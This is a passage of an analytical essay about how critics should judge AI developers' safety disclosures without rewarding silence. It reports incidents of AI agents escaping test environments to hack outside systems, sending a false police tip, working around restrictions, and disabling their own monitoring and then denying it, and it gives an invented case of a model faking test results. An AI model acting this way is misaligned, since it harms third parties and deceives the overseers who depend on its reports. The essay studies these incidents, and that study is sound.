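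None of these complaints was that OpenAI should have kept quiet. Albanese's last complaint was about the disclosure, but a phone call to the right official would have resolved it. The complaint about delay was fair for the roughly four weeks when OpenAI knew of the breach but hadn't reported it. Treating the whole period from June as concealment was less fair, because for up to eight weeks OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach. The government then took another two weeks to tell the public.

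The tabled messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to. Officials can therefore want a company to tell them sooner but tell the public later. Publishing at once may anger the government, but waiting may make a developer look as if it is hiding something.

Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the breach might have compromised three other government systems. According to Fortune, Albanese said that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had failed to detect the breach. The agencies had missed it for nearly three months, so any prosecution would rest on an incident that Australia might never have discovered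 without OpenAI's email. Lawyers at other AI companies would notice that, even though the charges would be for the breach and not for reporting it.

### The false police tip

On October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. The company called the impact minimal and admitted that in most of the cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

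Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the case that attracted the most attention. In July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam, but the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable".

Anthropic could have avoided this objection by reporting sooner or by having a system that caught the tip on the day the model sent it. Saying nothing would have avoided it only if the police had never traced the tip to Anthropic. That seems likely because the message was in a spam folder, so the company disclosed an embarrassing act that it could probably have kept secret.

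### Regulators and lawmakers

Governments have mostly reacted to what the models did, but they often learned about it from the developers. CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* reports that the July disclosures fueled calls for mandatory safety testing and tighter regulation. In August, members of Congress also asked about the hacks, and Mowshowitz's *AI #181* called their questions "remarkably good".

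By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

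Both developers had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. A third developer with similar incidents and no public reports might conclude that silence had kept it off the Commission's list. Outsiders would not know whether such a developer existed. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that much more severe incidents may have gone unreported or undetected. It includes two incidents that companies shared with METR anonymously, so some developers are evidently more willing to share incidents if they are not named. They may fear the public reaction or have to protect the confidentiality of customers or partners.

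The planned investigations don't treat voluntary disclosure as an offense, but if regulators question only the companies that report incidents, they could deter a hesitant developer from reporting about as much as if it were one. The Commission would weaken the incentive to stay silent by asking every large developer the same questions about containment.

### The June order

Publishing a risk finding would be most dangerous for a developer if a government shut down the developer's models in response. The US order of June 12 kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

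The incident reports and the risk report can't have contributed to the order, because they came after it. Anthropic published its first reports on its cybersecurity tests on July 30 and its risk report in August. The government might have acted on the June system card or on what Anthropic had previously published about Mythos's hacking abilities. But officials didn't depend on published documents, since Anthropic had agreed to let a government center test its models before release.

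The authorities cited national security, which is consistent with either source. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether a published finding played any part. If Anthropic believed one had, it didn't become noticeably more cautious about disclosure, since it reported three cases of unauthorized access within a month of getting its models back.

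### Developers' own words

The clearest examples of opponents using developers' statements against them involve reassurances. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California attacks the company's safety claims. Nathan Calvin's October list of complaints about Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reproduces, includes the company's letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic told lawmakers that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not evidence of "misaligned goals". It later walked the letter back, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

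Anthropic was more candid in its August post on the incidents than in its letter to Congress. In the post, the company blamed a failure of operational security and two problems with the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. One of Calvin's complaints was that the company had not told Congress the same thing.

Critics have also used developers' warnings against them. The Center for AI Safety's November statement contrasted Anthropic's warnings about self-improving AI with the company's efforts to build it. But the statement criticized Anthropic's conduct and didn't rely on any estimate in a risk report. Judging by the record so far, developers have more reason to be careful with comforting claims than with alarming ones.

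### Fewer, thinner or slower?

The number of incident reports grew during the months of heaviest criticism. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Forlini. Four days later, it described two recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied what it had done, and OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. The number of incidents Anthropic reported rose from three in July to four in September, and the company then added the cases in its October report.

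A rise in the number of published incidents doesn't prove that developers became more open. They were running more agents and searching their records more thoroughly, so they probably had more incidents to report. The share they published could have fallen while the number published rose, and only someone with access to their internal records could tell.

Some reports became more detailed. In August, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 test runs. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined one of those runs in depth and discussed the other eight, and an independent report came out alongside it. METR's November assessment, which concerns research speed rather than an incident, is the least detailed recent disclosure because of Anthropic's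 redactions.

Delays are harder to interpret.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents on the German wiki | From mid-May | Weeks before the public did | September, from outsiders |
| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 24, from Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic's fourth cybersecurity incident | January | August | September 9, from Anthropic |
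| Anthropic's false police tip | July | Within about two months | October 9, from Anthropic |

Anthropic published its January incident within about six weeks of finding it. The time between the event and its publication looks like the worst delay, but most of it passed before Anthropic noticed the incident. Critics who count only from the date of the event therefore penalize companies for searching their old records, because those searches produce reports that look late, and a company that never searches will have no late reports.

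The time between discovery and disclosure is a better test of candor. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the government, and at least 43 days passed before the public knew. The wiki case is worse, because OpenAI had decided not to publish it. These few cases show no clear trend toward faster or slower reporting, and the dates are too imprecise to reveal a small one.

OpenAI and Anthropic faced other pressures besides criticism. Outside investigators kept finding problems, state and foreign officials were demanding answers, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it legal reasons to disclose known problems. Any of these could have kept the reports coming even if criticism had made executives want to stop. Developers that no one is investigating would feel less of this pressure, and OpenAI and Anthropic's record doesn't show how they would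 behave.

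## How to criticize a safety document without rewarding silence

Critics can criticize a bad safety document harshly without rewarding silence, mainly by asking companies that published nothing the same questions. Some AI safety writers who want outsiders to scrutinize system cards more closely have proposed doing this routinely. They expect cards to get worse as models become more dangerous, because developers will have more reason to mislead readers. But they argue that a developer shouldn't face more hostility for a shoddy card than for no card, since that would hurt the more open developers and encourage all developers to say less. In the earlier model's terms, they want critics to raise the silence penalty along with the disclosure penalty.

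### Seven steps

1. Find out what rivals disclosed on the same point. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's rating of nine AI companies, has an appendix that lays out what each company has published on each topic. Suppose a critic wants to attack a developer for not running a trial of how much its newest model helps people do harm. According to the Index, none of the nine companies had run one on its flagship model.

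2. Decide whether the fault lies in the conduct, the claim or the disclosure. If a developer skipped a test, the fault is in its conduct. If it ran the test but drew too confident a conclusion, the fault is in the claim. If it hid the result or published it late, the fault is in the disclosure. When Anthropic revealed the hidden limit on Fable 5, critics had good reason to attack the limit. Whether Anthropic had buried the news too deep in the card was a separate complaint.

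3. State the standard. It can come from the company's own scaling policy, from a law, or from a published proposal such as *Audit Cards* (2025), which surveys what reports on AI evaluations should contain. A critic who just calls a card "irresponsible" gives the developer nothing to meet and other readers nothing to check. Stating the standard also makes it harder to judge one company more strictly than its rivals.

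4. Credit what the company revealed. One sentence is enough, and it should credit the publishing, not the conduct. Readers may know about a failed test only because the developer told them, but that doesn't make the failure any less serious.

5. Name the companies that haven't answered the same question. OpenAI was the only company in the Index to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It said the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". It was also the only company that the Future of Life Institute advised to assess such risks before broad internal use. Elsewhere the institute says the whole industry examines these risks too little, but someone who read only the recommendations might think the problem was OpenAI's alone.

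6. Ask for a specific correction. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* is a good example. It asks developers to report regularly on how well their models follow their "model specs", which are published descriptions of how the models should behave. It lists what to include, such as test results and significant violations, and points out where the information could go into documents that developers already publish. If a developer can't publish a result it relies on, a critic can ask it to show the result to an outside evaluator.

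7. Check the next document. Look for the correction, and for anything useful that has disappeared. Critics should report an improvement as publicly as they reported the fault, or the developer will get little benefit from fixing it.

What critics request in the sixth step can affect what a developer's staff look for. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* predicts that employees will be less likely to look for evidence of risk if outsiders mainly demand safety cases rather than risk reports. A *safety case* is an argument that a model is safe enough.

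Fifth, a critic should write that a rival "has not said" whether it ran a test, without implying that it has something to hide. Companies can have other reasons for saying little. The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies make few voluntary safety commitments partly because they deal with their regulators through different channels. It therefore gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules along with the evidence on each company.

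These steps take much longer than writing an angry post. A critic short of time could follow only the second and fifth, which keep the criticism from targeting the act of disclosure or singling out the discloser.

### The same criticism written twice

Suppose an invented company, Halden AI, publishes a system card for a model called Orrin. A harsh critic might write:

> Halden AI has admitted that its new model, Orrin, is a liar. In 14 of 200 coding tasks, Orrin faked its test results and told users that its work had passed. Halden tweaked the model, didn't bother to rerun the tests, and released it nine days later. Outside evaluators got just three days with it. Yet Halden has the nerve to call the risk "well controlled". No responsible company would publish a card like this, and nobody should trust Halden again.

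The critic makes five factual charges: the faked results, the missing retest, the release nine days later, the short time for evaluators and the unsupported reassurance. The rewritten version keeps them all:

> Halden AI should not have released Orrin without repeating a test that the model had failed. In 14 of 200 coding tasks, Orrin faked its test results and told users that its work had passed. Halden changed the model but didn't rerun the tests before releasing it nine days later, and it gave outside evaluators only three days. A developer that says it has fixed a problem should show that the fix works, so Halden has no basis for calling the risk "well controlled". We know about the faked results because Halden published them. Its rivals Castor and Bellwether released similar models this spring and have not said whether they ran such a test. Their models could be better or worse. Halden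 should rerun all 200 tasks on the released model and publish the results this month, and Castor and Bellwether should publish their own results. We will check all three companies' next cards.

The second version is at least as damaging to Halden, because it begins with the company's worst decision and explains why that decision was wrong. It drops the line that no responsible company would publish such a card, which condemned Halden for publishing. It also drops the advice never to trust Halden again, which gave the company no reason to rerun the test.

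The rewrite is about twice as long, and many readers will see only a headline or a short post. The comparison with rivals is most likely to be left out, so the short version should include it too: "After Orrin faked results in 14 of 200 tasks, Halden released it without retesting it. Castor and Bellwether haven't said whether they ran the test."

### Ratings that penalize silence

An organization that rates companies can apply a silence penalty to all of them at once. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 Index covers 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. Seven outside experts gave letter grades, with an F counting as zero, and the overall score is the average of the six area scores.

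The grading sheet on tests for dangerous capabilities marks companies that published nothing as "Not Mentioned". Four of the nine companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) got an F for risk assessment. Google DeepMind got a C+ for risk assessment, worth about 2.3 points, and a C overall, with a score of 2.01. If it had disclosed nothing about risk assessment and got an F there, its overall score would have fallen by about 0.4, to roughly a C−.

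The governance grades show more clearly that silence can lower a grade more than a bad record does. Reviewers criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways, but its whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, and it got a D+. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers, but they had published very little for reviewers to assess, and all three got an F.

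The institute has no formal rule that a missing answer scores zero. The penalty comes from the reviewers' judgment, and their judgments differed. On whistleblowing, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at the quiet companies, while others noted in the companies' favor that nobody had reported any incidents there. The institute also concedes that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

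One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and five of the nine did. xAI failed to answer for the first time since the first edition, and fell from fourth place to seventh. Reviewers had many other complaints about xAI, including "gaping holes" in its risk testing, so its silence may explain little of the fall. DeepSeek and Mistral, which had the two lowest scores, didn't answer either. A company won't disclose more because of a bad grade unless its customers, investors or regulators care about the grade.

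Ratings like this can also reward volume over substance. Several of the Index's indicators on information sharing record only whether a company signed or submitted something. Mistral and Z.ai, for example, signed commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that included publishing a safety framework, but neither has published one. Still, the reviewers gave Anthropic only a C+ for risk assessment, even though it publishes some of the longest system cards. They noted, among other faults, that nobody had independently audited its tests.

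A rating that only counted answers would have no such protection. Suppose a rating has ten questions. Company A answers all ten with vague assurances, Company B answers six with test results and methods, and Company C answers none. One scoring rule gives a point for any answer. Another gives nothing for an assurance, one point for a result, two for a result with its method, and three if an outsider has also checked it.

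| Company | Questions answered | Score if any answer counts | Score if only evidence counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (vague assurances) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B (results and methods) | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| C (silence) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Company B would be better off copying Company A under the first rule, while the second gives a vague disclosure no more credit than silence. A company should get the same disclosure points for a bad result as for a good one. The bad result can lower a separate safety grade, as long as a missing result lowers that grade at least as much. Otherwise the company would still gain by hiding the bad result.

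### When hypocrisy deserves some tolerance

Critics often accuse AI developers of hypocrisy for warning about dangers they are helping to create. Companies can avoid this charge by giving no warnings. *For Corporate Hypocrisy* (Fairfax, 2025) cites research suggesting that people judge a company more harshly if its bad behavior contradicts its public statements than if it behaves badly and says nothing.

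Some hypocrisy may be useful. In *Reformative Hypocrisy, and Paying Close Enough Attention to Selectively Reward It*, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch imagines several AI labs that all say nobody should be allowed to build artificial general intelligence without regulation. A lab that builds it anyway while calling for regulation practices "reformative" hypocrisy, because it uses some of its money and influence to support rules that would restrain it. A lab that builds it and calls regulation hopeless practices "erosive" hypocrisy, which weakens the idea that rules should exist. Labs that build it secretly, or that publicly support regulation while covertly undermining it, are worse still.

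Critch thinks critics usually shouldn't attack reformative hypocrisy, but warns that worse kinds can pass for it for a long time. The obvious check is a company's lobbying record, but the evidence on Anthropic's is conflicting. The Index's reviewers credited the company with generally positive engagement on AI policy, while the Center for AI Safety accused it in a November statement of lobbying to weaken safety bills. To find out which kind of hypocrisy this is, a critic would have to go through the bills and see what the company asked lawmakers to change.

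Patrick Haack, a management scholar at the University of Lausanne, and colleagues go further than Critch and argue that activists should sometimes tolerate companies that adopt a policy in name only, at least at first. In *Exploring the Institutionalization of Corporate Responsibility*, Haack and Schoeneborn model an industry in which each company has no policy, a superficial one or a serious one. The probability that a company moves from one state to another depends on how easily outsiders can see what it is doing.

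An example with invented figures shows how waiting could help. Suppose 100 companies have no safety policy. If critics scrutinize them all from the start, none risks adopting a superficial policy, and each year 5% of those without a policy adopt a serious one. After two years, about 10 companies have serious policies. Now suppose critics hold off for a year and 60 companies adopt superficial policies. When critics start checking in the second year, 30% of the 60 make their policies serious and the rest give up. Another 5% of the remaining 40 adopt serious policies, bringing the total to 20. In this example, waiting leads to more serious policies if more than about 13% of the superficial adopters follow through.

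Haack and Schoeneborn argue that early tolerance works best when few companies would go straight from no policy to a serious one, and when companies with serious policies would find it hard to drop them under scrutiny. The final version, *A bait-and-switch model of corporate social responsibility* (2021), also requires that the practice be hard to abandon. The argument is theoretical, and Haack and Schoeneborn acknowledge that the probabilities they assume need better evidence.

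The second condition fits AI system cards better than it fits developers' pledges. Developers kept publishing cards despite heavy criticism, but according to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development, even though they are among the most closely watched companies in the world.

HEC Lausanne's research summary *Left in the dark* (2016) advises activists to be cautious about alleging greenwashing in the early stages, especially where few companies have adopted serious policies. That advice makes most sense for AI companies that have never published a safety framework. If Z.ai or Mistral published a thin first framework, critics could reasonably list what was missing and wait for the second version before calling it a sham. The advice applies much less to Anthropic, which published its first scaling policy in 2023.

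Fairfax also defends corporate hypocrisy, but for nearly the opposite reason. Fairfax thinks hypocrisy is useful because people can expose it, and the shame of exposure pushes companies to tell the truth or change their behavior. Critics can combine the two arguments by going easy on a company's first attempt but not on repeated or deliberate deception. This limit matters more in AI than in the industries Haack and colleagues had in mind, because a year of tolerance could cover several generations of models.

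### The case against leniency

Some AI safety writers think critics are already far too gentle with AI developers. They argue that people in the field often know the companies' employees personally, and so treat the companies as honest partners who just need good questions. In their view, the companies reply with thoughtful essays and promises to do better while they keep racing, and the friendly tone delays stronger action. They point out that the scientific elite put much more pressure on He Jiankui for editing the genes of human embryos, and that the international reaction came much faster.

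These writers nevertheless accept that pressure can make companies less transparent if it falls disproportionately on the more open ones. They want more pressure on every major developer, in proportion to its faults. The seven steps are compatible with this because they affect who gets criticized and for what, without limiting how severe the criticism can be. The writers would also withhold credit for easy gestures, such as essays and vague statements of support for regulation, and give it for acts that could hurt the company, such as letting outside evaluators publish without its approval or reporting an incident before anyone else finds it. A critic could sensibly apply the same test when deciding what to credit in the fourth step.

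Sometimes a critic should accept the risk that a developer will disclose less. Redwood Research argues that outsiders should call the situation unacceptable if developers can't convincingly demonstrate safety. If a developer's risk report shows that its model is too dangerous to keep running, critics should demand that the developer stop running it, even though the developer disclosed the evidence itself and other developers will notice. Risk reports are of little use to outsiders who never act on them for fear that the next one won't be published.

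Another objection is that weak documents can be mistaken for evidence of safety. *Beware safety-washing* defines *safety-washing* as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that a company prioritizes safety. It warns that this confuses people about what matters, gives them a false sense of security, and reduces companies' incentive to do the real work. A critic who praises a long system card can contribute to all three. The best protection is to praise precisely. Halden can't easily use the sentence "Halden published its failure rate" to sell Orrin as safe.

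The deterrence claim is also convenient for companies, because an executive can answer almost any criticism by warning that it will make the industry less open, as Karnofsky did about criticism of broken promises. The warning may be sincere, but a critic can ask which passage the company cut, when, and which criticism led it to do so. If the company can't answer, its warning is only a prediction. Critics who depend on developers for access, funding or future jobs should be especially careful about accepting the warning, because they have their own reasons to find it persuasive.

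### Noticing a mistake in either direction

A critic can be both too harsh on open companies and too lenient on silent ones. The simplest check is to list everyone the critic has criticized over the past year. If nearly all of them are companies that publish a lot, the critic is probably adding to the penalty for disclosure and doing little to penalize silence.

Other signs appear only after the criticism.

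| What happens later | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The developer drops the result that the critic attacked, while rivals that nobody criticized still publish theirs | Too harsh |
| The developer still shows the result to outside evaluators but no longer publishes it | Too harsh, though it may be protecting secrets |
| The developer fixes the problem, and the critic is still attacking it for the old version | Too harsh |
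| The same flaw appears in the next two documents after the critic asked for a correction | Too lenient |
| The company quotes the critic's praise to customers or lawmakers as evidence that its model is safe | Too lenient |
| A reviewer with private access finds serious problems in something the critic had called adequate | Too lenient, or the public evidence was misleading |

Any one of these signs can mislead. Anthropic's September card left out the section on the UK AI Security Institute's tests, but the section was back in November. In September, a critic of the June card might have concluded that the criticism had gone too far. It helps to write down in advance what the next document should contain if the criticism works and what would be missing if it backfires, so that an unwelcome result is harder to explain away.

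A critic who finds they were too harsh can say publicly that the missing material was useful, ask the developer to restore it, and correct any errors in the criticism. A critic who was too lenient can withdraw the praise and take their unanswered request to people with more power over the company, such as large customers, investors or the officials who enforce disclosure laws.
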